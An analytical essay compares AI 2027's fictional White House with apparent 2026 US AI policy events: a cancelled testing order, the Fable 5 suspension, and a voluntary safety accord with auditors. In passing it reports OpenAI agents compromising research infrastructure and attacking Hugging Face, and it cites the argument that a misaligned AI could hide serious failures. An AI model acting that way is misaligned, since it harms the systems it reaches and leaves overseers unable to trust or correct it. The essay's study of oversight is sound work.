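In May, the administration prepared an order that would let developers voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary tests could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

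His explanation closely resembles "Why stop when we are winning?", the argument that persuades the President in AI 2027's race ending. The resemblance makes that thinly argued scene more believable. Still, refusing a treaty with China would be a much larger decision than postponing a voluntary testing scheme, and more people would presumably try to influence it.

According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest known hacking models, supported voluntary testing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were also developing advanced models, lobbied against it. In the story, by contrast, OpenBrain relies on the President's support and its trailing rivals call for regulation.

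The government was divided too. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent privately complained about slow progress and that the response to Mythos set off a dispute over who was in charge. The fictional White House acts as one body far more easily. Players in RAND's exercises represent different departments, but they have only two hours, which leaves little time to play out weeks of bureaucratic manoeuvring.

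Public opinion did not prevent the postponement. Kahn cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. AI 2027 attributes much of its slowdown to public pressure. A president may not respond to views expressed in polls unless voters care more about AI than about other issues.

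Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that provided for voluntary reviews of up to a month, Newsday (2026) reported. Ten days later his administration took much stronger action. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer.

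Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The letter gave no details, and the demonstration the company reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations until then. The restrictions on Fable 5 ended after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

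The cancelled ceremony on its own suggested that this president would resist even voluntary tests, while the June order suggested that he would act forcefully on weak evidence. Such different decisions less than a month apart support Patel's suspicion that small changes could send AI 2027 in a different direction, and they make a committee that could vote either way look fairly realistic. However, the June order restricted who could use two finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop developing new ones, so it is only modest evidence that the government would halt automated AI research.

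### Foreign access and published failures

Thefts of AI models are unmistakable in AI 2027 and common in Intelligence Rising, but real incidents may be less clear. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* mentions that in April Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. An intruder can use a model without obtaining its weights, and a rival can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. Officials would find it harder to judge the loss in these cases than if thieves had taken the weights.

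After Agent-2 was stolen, OpenBrain purged some of its foreign employees. The June order went further and kept all of Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, though the government was reportedly concerned about a bypassed safeguard rather than a theft.

AI 2027 is less convincing about how evidence of misalignment becomes public. In the story a whistleblower reveals it, but real companies publish some of this evidence themselves. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and by late July Kokotajlo was discussing another OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in a podcast. When the host asked why developers could not keep fixing such failures as they appeared, Kokotajlo answered that a capable misaligned AI might hide the most serious ones until it was too late to fix them (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

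Publication may make a strong official response less likely, because a company that reports a failure together with its solution appears to be in control. A leaked memo is also evidence that the company was hiding something, which gives officials a second reason to step in. The uproar in AI 2027 therefore depends on OpenBrain's secrecy as well as on Agent-4's behaviour.

The government's strongest measures in spring 2026 dealt with people misusing AI, not with AI that had the wrong goals. Its September agreement with the companies came after the incidents at OpenAI. Those incidents may have contributed to the agreement, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

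### The White House accord and the Oversight Committee

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies and a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

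| | Oversight Committee in AI 2027 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | One | Six |
| Who checks safety | Company leaders and officials | Company teams, boards and auditors hired by the companies |
| What prompts action | A leaked memo about one model | Agreed dates |
| Power to stop a model | A majority vote | None that binds a company |

The accord addresses a weakness of the fictional White House, which gets almost all its information about OpenBrain's models from OpenBrain. An outside auditor could give officials a second opinion before a crisis. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so the value of that opinion depends on how much access the auditor gets and whether officials see the full findings.

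If an auditor found evidence against a model like the evidence against Agent-4, the accord could not force the company to stop using it. The government might have other means, since it did not need an accord to restrict Fable 5 in June. The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Officials may also have standards that outsiders cannot see. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing advanced models under his June order. A secret threshold puts less pressure on officials than the agreed thresholds MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, because hardly anyone outside the government would know that a model had crossed it.

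### How AI 2027's authors grade themselves

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Measurable progress had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on how the group combined the categories of prediction. Giving every prediction equal weight raised the average to 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the group preferred the lower estimate. It judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

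At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It then moved its forecasts earlier, and by November they had returned to 2027.

The grades are very little help in judging the scenario's politics, because an author could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about how a president would act. The grades cover AI progress, companies' revenue and similar matters in 2025, before the fictional White House makes any of its important choices.

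AI 2027 made one error that matters for the political story. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group found that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. A president dealing with several nearly equal companies will hear conflicting advice, as Trump did in May. He can also restrict one company's model without giving up the country's lead, as the President does in Steven's scenario.

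### Readers in the White House

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance. It is much harder to tell whether the scenario influenced his decisions. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes him as a former champion of deregulation who became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. AI 2027 may have helped him see why a model like Mythos mattered, but a demonstration of the model's hacking ability could have alarmed someone who had never read the scenario.

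Officials can also make a forecast wrong by reading it and acting differently. If a future president remembered the "race" ending of AI 2027 and asked for independent tests before trusting a company's assurances, AI 2027 would have predicted that president's behaviour badly because its warning had worked. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors cannot control which lesson an official takes from the story, and another reader might remember mainly the Chinese theft and begin racing sooner.
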